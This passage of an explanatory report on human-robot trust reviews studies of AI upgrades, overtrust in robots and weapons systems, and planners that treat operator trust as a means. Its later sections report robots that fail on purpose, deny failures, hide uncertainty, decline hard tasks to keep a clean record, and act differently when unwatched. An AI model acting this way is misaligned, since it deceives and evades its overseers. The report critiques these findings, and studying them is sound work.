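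compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the upgrade adds no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new version fails on every case the old one handled correctly.

The payments in the experiment show why a few new errors can do so much harm. Workers gained 4 cents when they accepted a correct answer and lost 16 cents when they accepted a wrong one. They could instead use an alternative that was always right, but it earned them nothing. Suppose the old AI is wrong about 20 objects out of 100, all of them blue squares. A worker who has learned this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20.

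Suppose the upgraded AI is wrong about only 15 objects, none of them blue squares. A worker who still follows the old rule accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. The compatibility score is 65 ÷ 80, or 0.81, which doesn't look alarming. If all 15 errors were among the blue squares, the score would be 1 and the worker would still earn $3.20. They could earn up to 20 cents more by learning which blue squares the AI now gets right.

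In the real experiment, workers gradually learned the new pattern of errors, so the harm depends on how long relearning takes and how much damage each mistake does in the meantime.

Besides the hospital model, Bansal and colleagues retrained one that predicted whether offenders would commit another crime, with a compatibility score of 0.72, and one that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay, with a score of 0.66. Their penalty for new errors changes what the training program tries to minimise:

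total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

The designer chooses the number λ, which sets how heavily new errors count.

The score treats all new errors alike, although they do the most harm where people have stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. A new version raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes errors on those patients. The errors would matter much less to a colleague who always checked those predictions. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) used existing data to test updates tailored to individual users. In one set of tests, eight versions of the method ranged on average from about 6% worse to 10% better than ordinary compatible training.

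*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) used simulations, without human participants, to explore whether people could make better use of a less accurate AI. The simulations assumed that a person accepts advice when the AI's confidence is high enough and otherwise does the task alone, which takes effort. Errors on low-confidence cases then matter less, because the person ignores that advice. Training the AI for the team's expected score often raised that score while lowering the AI's accuracy.

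When the researchers counted actual right and wrong decisions, the score fell in all eight tests on real data, which covered two types of model and four datasets. It rose only on artificial data. The expected score gives extra credit for being more confident in a right answer, which seems to explain much of the apparent gain. The study therefore shows that the most accurate AI can in principle be the worse teammate, but it gives little reason to build a less accurate one.

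Later experiments have examined whether users notice when an AI changes. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs. Over eight searches, the website they used switched at random between an old face-recognition model and a much better one, without telling them which was running. After each search from the second on, participants said whether the model had changed. They were right 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, although on average they rated the better model as more accurate.

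Participants found 63% of the correct matches in the better model's results and 56% in the old model's, and they made false identifications about as often with both. Mohanty and colleagues describe this as a minimal improvement in team performance. But their measure covers only the matches that each model retrieved, and the better model retrieved 76% of all correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one. The teams therefore probably improved more than the first two percentages suggest.

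The study supports one step in Bansal and colleagues' explanation, that people may keep old habits because they don't notice an upgrade. It doesn't reproduce their finding, because no one used the old model long enough to learn its weaknesses. Even a clear improvement can lose something a user relied on. In a separate diary study with ten regular users of a photo-identification site, one user found that a correct match ranked second in the old model's results but was missing from the new model's.

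New errors can also have lasting effects. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confident but wrong answers lowered people's trust over many later interactions. When the errors involved one type of question, trust fell for that type. This distrust helps people avoid the new errors, but it may persist after engineers fix the fault in the next release.

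Telling users about an upgrade may not be enough, because they tend to assume it is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each round of corrections, the agent received an update that could make it better or worse. Participants were best at judging whether it had improved when they saw the two versions side by side in a situation where the versions' scores differed most. The advantage was clearest when the update had made the agent worse. Before a software release, a squadron could use the same method to show pilots where the new drone behaves most differently from the old one.

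The warning sign of a bad upgrade is that the machine's test scores rise while the team's results fall. Designers can confirm the cause by checking which wrong answers operators accepted after the release. If many come from types of cases where operators previously had good reason to trust the machine, the upgrade has probably made their knowledge of when to trust it out of date.

### When the mission should come first

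Protecting trust helps later cooperation, so it matters less when there will be little or none. Suppose the scout's unexplained shortcut saves six minutes today but makes the operator more cautious, which adds half a minute to each later outing. The shortcut is worth taking if fewer than 12 outings remain. On the last outing, or in an emergency the team may not survive, future trust no longer affects the choice. Keeping to a worse route for the operator's comfort would then harm the mission with no later benefit.

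Trust can still matter within a single mission if someone is able to stop the machine. If the shortcut saves six minutes when the operator allows it and loses nine when they press stop, it is worth taking only if the chance of a stop is below 40%. A robot that ignores this possibility will overestimate the shortcut's value. The argument for putting the mission first is therefore strongest when nobody has time to intervene, as when Auto GCAS pulls up an aircraft with an unconscious pilot. Even then, the system has to be on, so its designers first had to limit nuisance activations in ordinary flying. The effects of an emergency also rarely stay within one mission, because other operators will hear about what the machine did.

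The other argument for putting the mission first is that success builds trust by itself. The riverbed experiment partly supports this. Ratings of the silent robot recovered when its shortcut worked, and by the end the outcome affected ratings twice as much as the explanation did. A designer who had to choose between the two would have reason to choose a robot that succeeds.

However, that comparison overstates the effect of success. The 1.6-point gap between success and failure includes trust lost through failure as well as any gained through success. The silent robot that succeeded was not rated significantly higher in the end than the explaining robot that failed. By chance, the groups whose robot would later succeed had also rated it higher on benevolence before it left the route, so the outcome may explain slightly less of the final difference than it seems to.

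The experiment also guaranteed that every participant would see the outcome. A real operator might press stop just after the turn, when trust in the silent robot had fallen, and never learn that the shortcut would have worked. Success can repair trust only if the operator lets the robot finish. In this case, an explanation would have made operators more likely to do so without adding measurable workload, so the robot could have explained itself and still put the mission first.

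Mission success may do less to restore trust when a robot has put its teammate at risk. In the explosives experiment, participants gave their final opinions of the guide after learning that each mission had succeeded. They still liked the guide less when it had chosen speed than when it had made a mistake. They were also somewhat less willing to take it on another mission, though that difference was not statistically significant in such a small group.

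Neither experiment tested a true emergency or measured whether people relied on the robot afterwards. The experiments show that good results can win back some trust after a surprise, at least among students in a simulation, but not how many successes a robot would need to make up for a failure. Kox and colleagues cite earlier research in which failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. A robot that is right only slightly more often than wrong could therefore lose trust over time, even if its unexpected choices help the mission on average.

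## What goes wrong when winning trust comes first?

A designer can raise people's trust in a machine without improving the machine. A warmer voice or a reassuring name may be enough, and both cost less than a better sensor. If the designer's goal is trust, such changes count as progress. But people who trust a machine more than its performance warrants watch it less and accept more of its mistakes, so putting trust first can produce misuse.

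Suppose the scout goes wrong on 5% of its outings, and an operator who is watching stops it in time four times out of five. If the operator always watches, the team loses 1% of outings. The designer then gives the scout a friendlier voice, and the operator starts to leave it unwatched half the time. Losses rise to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%. A questionnaire would show that trust had improved, though the scout drives just as it did before. The operator has more time for other work, but the change is worthwhile only if that time is worth more than the extra losses.

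### Trust without better results

A small study suggests that a robot's manner can raise trust more than it raises performance. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, March 2026) describes a pilot in which 29 people each worked on a two-part puzzle with a small talking robot. They first had to pick a culprit from 24 suspects by asking yes-or-no questions that only the robot could answer. They then searched technical logs for a location that the robot did not know either, so it could offer only general advice. One version of the robot offered encouragement, sympathy and help without being asked. The other answered questions, gave basic guidance and checked in briefly when people fell silent.

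Heron and Lau's main analysis covered 24 of the sessions. The 14 people with the encouraging robot rated their trust at 67 out of 100 on average, while the 10 with the plainer robot rated theirs at 39. Accuracy on the puzzles averaged 66% with the encouraging robot and 60% with the plainer one, a gap that chance could easily explain.

The encouraging robot may have been more useful than the other, so some of the extra trust in it may have been justified. It gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the other. Nine of the 14 people with the encouraging robot found the culprit, compared with three of the 10 others, though with so few people that difference could be chance.

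The trust result is also uncertain. Some people missed their appointments and replacements took the next free session, so the assignment to robots was not fully random. The main analysis left out five sessions in which the robot could not understand most of what people said. With those sessions included, the estimated gain in trust fell by about half and might have been zero. The study measured trust by questionnaire, so it can't show whether people would have accepted bad advice from the robot they rated higher.

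Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) had participants in a simulated emergency choose between a robot's directions and a crowd heading another way. Explanations from the robot made participants more likely to follow it, even when the explanations contained no useful information. A designer who judged the explanations by how many people followed the robot would have kept the useless ones.

A product's name and early successes can also inflate trust in it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla sold driver-assistance software as "Full Self-Driving" although drivers still had to supervise it. In 2016 the company's president tested its Autopilot and admitted to missing exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The first fatal American crash involving Autopilot happened weeks later, when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a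 bright sky. The driver had recently posted a video of the car avoiding a truck, according to Breaking Defense, but that success didn't show that Autopilot could detect a white trailer.

American regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by Tesla drivers seemed to play a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. A designer who wanted only to raise trust would have had no reason to make either change.

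### Following a robot during a fire alarm

People may rely heavily on a robot they have just seen perform unreliably. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) asked 26 people to follow a robot to a meeting room. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered the robot, which had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. In the faulty runs, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

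While the participants sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had entered through. All 26 followed it, including the half who had seen it go wrong minutes before.

Further trials brought the total to 42 people. In some, an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down, and in others the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way. Most people it directed there did not take the safe way out. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) report in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 27 of 29 people followed or stood by a robot that had failed.

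It is less clear that these people trusted the robot. Many had not noticed the exit sign and may not have realised they had a choice. Some assumed the experiment was safe. Following the robot was not obviously foolish either, since it pointed away from the smoky hallway they had come through. The dark room is better evidence of misuse, but few people faced it.

People may even comply with a robot they suspect is dangerous. Wagner and colleagues describe another study in which a robot asked to enter a locked dormitory. Of the 15 people who thought it might be a bomb threat, 13 let it in. A designer who measured trust by compliance would have concluded that people trusted both robots highly.

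People are less forgiving of a robot's mistakes on a computer screen. In Wagner and colleagues' online mazes, the share of people who chose to follow the robot halved after one failure when the researchers described the task as an emergency, and fell by 30% when only a small bonus was at stake. Some people in the bonus version said they no longer trusted the robot but thought a poor guide was better than none.

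*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reported a later virtual experiment that compared a robot that led people all the way out with a series of robots that each pointed to the next. The table shows how many people followed.

| What people had seen | One robot led the way | Several robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
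| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both the mistake and the crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) also found high compliance in a real building. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, they triggered a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 people, and 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. That figure combines all the conditions, so it doesn't show whether people would overlook a robot's earlier mistake. The evidence that people overlook such mistakes in a real building still comes mainly from the 2016 experiment.

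Simulation alone may not explain why results differ between screens and real buildings. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality and found closely matching exit choices and trust ratings. A sense of danger may matter more, since *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people rely on a faulty robot more when their safety seems to depend on it, perhaps because they hand it some of the responsibility. If danger does increase reliance, tests in a calm laboratory could underestimate misuse in combat.

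### What happened with Patriot in 2003

The history of the Patriot air-defence system shows what can happen when people, for whatever reason, rely on a system more than its reliability justifies, although nobody designed the Patriot to win trust.

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them. It can label each one as friendly, hostile or unknown based on its speed, position, electronic emissions and reply to an identification signal. The crew can identify targets themselves, let the system pick out threats but decide themselves whether to fire, or let it fire automatically unless someone stops it.

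Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system picked out the target and a person then confirmed an engagement based on a wrong identification. That confirmation protects an aircraft only if the person has the time and information to notice the error.

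Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system and warned that crews would have "very limited" time to decide once the system classified a target as a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission. Critics also faulted the training for teaching rote drills instead of judgement. Together with Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, this left crews inclined towards "trusting the system without question".

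A system's reputation from one war can mislead crews in the next if the mix of friendly and enemy tracks changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system labels 99% of tracks correctly. If 100 enemy missiles and 100 friendly aircraft come within range, it will label 99 missiles and one aircraft as hostile, so a hostile label is almost always right. If there are instead 10 missiles and 5,000 friendly aircraft, it will label about 10 missiles and 50 aircraft as hostile. The system is as accurate as before, but five out of six hostile labels are now wrong, and a crew that fires on all of them will mostly be firing at friendly aircraft.

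ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, treats such risks as design problems rather than operator problems, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. The Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons partly addresses this concern through its rules on testing and controls. But design is only part of the explanation. The Navy has used its Aegis system, which has similar automatic modes, with more human judgement. Several sailors work on identifying an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty.

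This approach has failed too. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, under attack from Iranian boats and expecting worse, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported it as a descending military one, so relying less on the machine would not have saved the airliner.

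### A little knowledge of AI

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, is a form of misuse. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, using a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults across nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

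People with the least background in AI tended to be wary of it, while those with a little tended to rely on it too much. People with more background relied on it more appropriately. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. If it holds for soldiers, a short, impressive demonstration could move them straight from wariness to overreliance.

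The top of this curve doesn't represent expert knowledge, however. The measure of background combined a two-question quiz with people's experience of AI tools and how much they had heard about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions correctly.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the civilians 11.6%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, but this made almost no difference to the civilians. The two groups' average trust in AI was almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a designer who looked only at trust scores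 would have missed a large difference in reliance.

The researchers think the cadets' training may explain their better calibration, though they did not test this. The cadets' greater skill at the task may also explain it. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, about the score expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested adviser, so some of the civilians' extra switching may have been sensible.

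### The work that doesn't get done

Putting trust first can also reduce output, even if nobody relies on the machine too much. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot that maximised trust alone is one example. To see why, suppose each success raises the operator's trust by one point and each failure lowers it by four. A robot that maximises trust will accept a task only if its chance of success is above 80%. If the mission gains 10 points from a success and loses five from a failure, the task is worth trying if that chance is above one in three. The robot will therefore avoid every task whose chance of success falls between those two levels, although attempting them would help the mission on average.

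A robot that declined hard tasks to win trust would have a record that looked excellent, because it would rarely fail. Designers can detect this problem by counting the tasks the robot declines as well as those it completes. A rising success rate with falling total output suggests that the robot is choosing easy work.

The robot may also ask too many questions, because operators are less likely to blame it for a decision they approved. If a wrong turn wastes nine minutes, a question takes half a minute, and the operator always knows the answer, asking saves time on average only when the chance of a wrong turn is above about 6%. A robot that asks at each of 40 junctions uses 20 minutes of the operator's time, even if it was unlikely to take a wrong turn at any of them.

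A robot can win trust more easily by hiding its uncertainty than by asking the operator. If the scout is only 60% sure that the streambed is dry, it may seem more competent if it reports a dry streambed without mentioning its doubt. The operator then lacks the information needed to decide whether to stop it. The gain in trust may not last, since a few confident errors can lower trust over many later interactions.

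Even friendly behaviour takes time. In Heron and Lau's pilot, the encouraging robot replied more slowly, and its sessions averaged about two minutes longer, though the difference in length could be due to chance. Wagner warned that people might slow their own evacuation to talk to a robot or marvel at it, and recommended that evacuation robots keep interactions short.

### Does a new machine need trust first?

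The main argument for putting trust first is that a machine is of no benefit if people won't use it. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) wrote that people often need to trust autonomous robots before they will adopt them and use them correctly, but also found that people tend to trust robots too much. Both concerns matter in evacuations. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. A robot that could persuade them to leave might save lives, so Wagner's 2021 paper recommends that such robots look and act authoritative.

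Greater acceptance of the machine generally helps a team only when the machine is more accurate than the operator. Designers therefore need to know how accurate the machine is before encouraging people to rely on it.

Wagner's design principles follow that order. The first is "do no harm", as it was for Auto GCAS. Developers should deploy an evacuation robot only after showing that it will not send people towards danger or slow them down, and no robot is better than one that adds to the risk. *Overtrusting robots* quotes a similar point from the European Commission, which calls trustworthiness, not just trust, a prerequisite for people to take up digital technology.

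The need for adoption can therefore justify giving up some early performance so that people can see what a tested machine does well and badly. The scout could begin on routes where the operator can watch it and a failure would do little harm, even if it would be more useful elsewhere. This period should end once operators rely on the scout about as much as its record supports, because more trust would then lead to misuse.

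Trust-building should also cover the work that the machine will do. Australian military doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, bases mutual trust on competence in the assigned task. Carrying water reliably for a month does not show that a robotic scout can assess a riverbed. If it handles gravel well and mud badly, its operator should see both before a patrol depends on it.

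## Can a robot treat trust as a means to the mission?

A robot's planner can take the operator's trust into account even when it is rewarded only for the mission. It predicts that an operator with little trust will stop the robot more often, and it chooses actions partly to avoid that. In several experiments since 2018, teams with such a robot scored higher than teams whose robot ignored trust. The same reasoning can also lead a robot to mislead people, or to take risks while they are busy.

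### Planning around a hidden quantity

The robot has no sensor for trust, so its planner assigns a probability to each level of trust the person might have and updates these probabilities from what the person does. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the scout's planner starts with an even chance that its operator's trust is high or low. Operators with high trust stop an unexpected detour 10% of the time, and operators with low trust stop it 60% of the time. If the operator lets the detour continue, the probability that trust is high rises from 50% to (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 69%. If the operator presses stop, it falls from 50% to 14%.

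The planner also needs a rule for how each event changes trust, and another for how trust affects the chance of an intervention. It can then compare sequences of actions several steps ahead. An action may be worth taking because it earns points, because it changes trust, or because the person's response reveals how much they trust the robot. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

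### Bottles before the wine glass

Chen and colleagues built such a planner in 2018 for their table-clearing robot and added robot failures to it in 2020. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or takes the object themselves. The team scores points as follows.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes it |
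|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

These points determine how sure a person should be before leaving an object to the robot. If the robot has a chance *p* of lifting the glass safely, letting it try earns 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, while taking the glass earns zero. Letting it try is therefore better only if *p* is above 75%. For the can, the average is 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. Dropping a bottle loses no points, so the robot may as well try.

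To find out how people actually behave, the researchers collected usable data from 222 people online. Participants watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. The model calculates the next level of trust as

new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation

with separate values of α and β for each kind of event, such as a success with the can. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with the largest falls among people who had trusted the robot most. Interventions left trust about the same or slightly lower.

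To calculate the chance of an intervention, the model first converts trust into the person's belief that the robot will succeed with that object. It then calculates *v*, the average points the person should expect from letting the robot try, and sets the chance that they let it try at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*v*). For the glass, a belief of 75% makes *v* zero, so the person lets the robot try half the time. A belief of 90% raises that to 86%, and a belief of 60% lowers it to 14%. A modest change in trust can therefore greatly change the chance of an intervention for the glass, but it has much less effect for the bottles, where *v* is never negative.

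The best plan under this model is to start with the bottles and take the glass last. The researchers compared it with a plan that ignored trust and started with the glass because it was worth the most. They tested both plans on 201 people online, who again watched videos, and on 20 people who worked with the real robot. Each group was split evenly between the plans. When the robot started with the bottles, people online intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With the real robot, nobody intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71%. Teams with the bottles-first plan also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

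But average trust did not differ clearly between the two plans. The researchers suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones, so participants who let the robot lift the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once. The bottles-first robot did better because it had earned some trust before it reached for the glass.

Two features of the experiments made the planner's job easy. The robot had to clear all five objects anyway, so changing the order barely reduced performance, while the scout loses six minutes whenever it keeps to the treeline. The robot also never failed, so fewer interventions were always better. The experiments show that a planner can help people to rely on a trustworthy machine, but not how much performance it should give up to do so.

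The evidence that the planner needs to account for trust at all is also weaker than it appears from the results. A version of the model in which people's beliefs about the robot never changed predicted their choices almost as well as the version with trust. Its log-likelihood was −156.40, compared with −153.37 for the version with trust, where a value closer to zero means a better fit. Some improvement was likely in any case, because the version with trust has more adjustable parameters.

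### Failing on purpose

In 2020 the researchers used the fitted model to simulate, without human participants, a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. At that failure rate, letting the robot try scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the team does much better if the person takes the glass. A planner that treats trust as a means can therefore raise the team's expected score by reducing the person's trust in the robot.

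The researchers gave the simulated robot the option of failing deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best plan was to reach for the can first, to see what the person would do. If the person let the robot take it, the planner inferred that trust was high. The robot then dropped the bottles to make the person more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. If the person took the can, the planner inferred that trust was already low, and the robot did not need to drop anything.

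Dropping all three bottles gives up 0.9 points. That is worthwhile if it makes the person more than about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot (0.9 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 0.12). At the original reward of 1 point a bottle, the reduction would have had to exceed 38 percentage points, so deliberate failure was much easier to justify at the lower reward.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.36 points, while a robot that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The trust-maximising robot started with the glass, because people were most likely to intervene at the beginning and a failure would reduce trust the least then. The difference of 0.29 points is roughly the value of one bottle. The comparison shows that maximising trust can reduce performance, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from deliberate failure, because the two robots pursued different goals throughout.

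One objection is that this robot deceives its teammate. The person correctly learns not to leave the glass to the robot, but only because the robot has misled them about how well it handles bottles. Chen and colleagues point out that human teammates can tell each other what to expect, while their robot arm could not speak. The robot and the person also share a score, so the deception is meant to benefit both.

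Those points explain the behavior better than they justify it. The robot used deception because its planner had no honest way to hand over the glass. If it could leave the glass to the person, it would avoid the −7.8 points and could collect up to 2.9 points from the other objects. It could signal this without a voice, using a light or a retracted arm. The scout's list of available actions should therefore include "stop and ask" before anyone runs the planner.

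Deliberate failure also undermines the trust model used to justify it. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, and they fitted the model's trust rules to people who had no reason to suspect deception. An operator who finds out that the robot sometimes fails on purpose can no longer learn much from its failures. The operator may also start doing the robot's easy jobs, since the model uses a single trust value for everything the robot does.

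That single number leaves out other things that affect people's reactions. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve shape puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Ratings of its trustworthiness and intelligence fell less when it repeated the same failure than when it failed in three different ways. To predict this difference, a planner would need to keep a record of the kinds of failure as well as the current level of trust.

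A robot that could speak would not necessarily be honest. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared what a robot might say after failing in a delivery task. The model, fitted to data from human participants, suggested that a long explanation was best for repairing trust and that denying the failure was best for preventing a loss of trust. A planner that maintains trust only to prevent interventions could therefore choose denial. The designer can prevent this by removing false statements from the robot's options.

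Honesty may not reduce trust much. In the puzzle experiment, people gave higher ratings to robots that acknowledged a failure than to robots that carried on as if nothing had happened. This was true even when the robot said only that something might have gone wrong, apologised and left any repair to the person.

Deception is more worrying when the robot and the person have different goals. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, give the example of a robot and a person setting a table, where each would prefer the other to carry the plates. The robot can easily carry two at a time. But if the person assumes the robot never acts just to influence them, the robot's best plan is to bring only one, so that the person concludes carrying is hard for it and fetches the rest. In one version of the example, this raises the robot's score from 2.4 to 2.8, lowers the person's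 from 4 to 2, and means that three plates reach the table instead of four.

They then tested a similar strategy on ten volunteers, who helped a simulated robot balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers wanted a robot that kept people involved, as a rehabilitation robot should, so it began by pushing the pole off balance. The volunteers did more of the work, but the pole stayed upright for less time. The volunteers also concluded that the robot did not share the goal of keeping the pole upright. Their agreement that it did averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6 for a robot that always helped.

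Neither robot needed an explicit goal of deceiving people. A planner that predicts how a trusting person will react can find misleading actions by itself if they raise its score. If that score measures only success at the robot's own task, and not the team's mission, the planner may use the operator's trust against the operator's interests.

### Expected plans first, cheaper plans later

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues apply the same idea to a supervisor who cannot watch the robot all the time. As described earlier, their robot usually takes the plan the supervisor expects while trust is low, and the cheapest plan once trust is high. The choice depends on a simple rule for how trust moves between four levels:

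- If the robot follows the expected plan, trust rises by one level.
- If it follows an unexpected plan and nobody is watching, trust also rises by one level, because the supervisor sees only that the job is done.
- If it follows an unexpected plan and the supervisor is watching, trust stays the same or falls by one level. The more unexpected the plan, the more likely a fall.

Trust can't rise above the top level. In the settings tested, trust always fell when the supervisor saw the most efficient plan.

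One of their examples is a Mars rover supervised by an astronaut. The rover can carry several samples at once, but the astronaut thinks it must empty its store before collecting another, so he or she expects a longer plan than necessary. The best policy was to follow the expected plan at the three lower levels of trust and the most efficient plan only at the highest. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had a long-run value of −179.34, compared with −415.89 for always following the expected plan. Values closer to zero are better, so the adaptive policy reduced the loss by more than half. These values were calculated from the model, and no people took part.

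The 2023 experiment with 79 people tested the idea on a simpler map. Trust ended at 0.74 with the adaptive robot and at 0.385 with the robot that always took the most efficient plan. The published statistics imply that these figures come from only 18 and 13 people. About 52 of the 79 seem to have remained across the four groups after the researchers removed participants who had rarely watched the robot.

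Participants in this experiment filled in a questionnaire after each round, and the program used their answers, so the robot did not have to estimate trust. The researchers left for later work a version in which the robot cannot observe trust directly. A scout robot could not ask its operator four questions after every outing, so it would have to infer trust from the operator's interventions and would sometimes be wrong.

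The researchers' own rule suggests that trust in the adaptive robot would not catch up with trust in the robot that always followed the expected plan, although they expected it to eventually. They estimated that people watched in 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of rounds, from the lowest trust level to the highest. With those rates, the robot that always follows the expected plan reaches the top level and stays there. The adaptive robot keeps losing trust when someone sees it take a more efficient plan, and then has to win it back. In the long run, it would be at the top level in about 57% of rounds, the third in 28% and the second in 15%.

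This is not necessarily a flaw, because a robot that treats trust as a means should use some of the trust it has built up if the savings are large enough. However, a supervisor would see an unexpected plan in more than a quarter of all rounds, which may be too often for a military operator who has to decide each time whether to press stop.

### How large were the savings?

The researchers also compared total cost, which combined the cost of the robot's plans with the minutes people spent watching. It averaged 156 with the adaptive robot and 3,170 with the robot that always followed the expected plan. They reported a *t* value of 9.63, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its estimated uncertainty. A larger *t* value is stronger evidence that the groups differ.

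That value looks too large. With one total per participant, the published averages and standard deviations give a *t* value between about 2 and 4, depending on the group sizes and the version of the test. Counting each of the ten rounds as a separate observation would give about 10, but ten rounds with the same person are not independent. The standard deviation for the robot that always followed the expected plan, 4,045, is also hard to explain. Ten rounds of its highest-cost plan would total only about 5,000, so totals for individual people could not vary that much. The adaptive robot almost certainly had lower plan costs on these maps, but the test does not show how strong the evidence is.

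One map also seems to account for most of the saving. The robot had a different task and map at each level of trust. On the first three maps, the expected plan took 2 to 9 more points than the most efficient one. On the map for the highest level, the expected plan took 500 points and the most efficient took 19. The robot that always followed the expected plan gained trust quickly and then had to take the 500-point plan repeatedly. If the gap on that map had also been 9 points, the adaptive robot would have saved far less.

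### Supervisors who stop watching

Part of the benefit in this experiment comes from people who stop watching the robot and do other work. This is a real gain only if the robot's model of the task is correct, which the researchers assume. The payments in their game show how much the gain depends on that assumption.

A participant who left the robot unwatched earned 100 points if it succeeded and another 100 for labeling images. The main description of the game says that an unwatched failure cost 200 points. Someone who watched earned 100 points if the robot succeeded, or 50 if they stopped it before it failed. If the robot would fail in a share *q* of rounds, and a person who watches always stops it in time, the two choices are worth

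not watching = 200(1 − *q*) − 200*q*

watching = 100(1 − *q*) + 50*q*

The two are equal when *q* is 2/7, so not watching is the better choice as long as the robot fails in fewer than about 29% of rounds. The instructions given to participants were slightly different and let them keep the labeling points after a failure, which raises the threshold to 40%.

Few commanders would accept a scout that failed on a quarter of its unwatched missions. Such a robot is acceptable in the game because a failure loses no more points than a success earns. If an unwatched failure lost 5,000 points, not watching would score better only if the robot failed in less than about 2% of rounds. Designers who use this kind of planner therefore need a realistic penalty for unwatched failures and a tested failure rate.

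Under the rule for trust, an unwatched robot gains trust whenever it appears to have done the job, even if its plan was dangerous and it was lucky. The operator then watches less and has fewer chances to notice such plans. A robot with a slightly wrong map could reach the highest level of trust this way, and the first failure anyone noticed might be serious.

### Robots that ask for help

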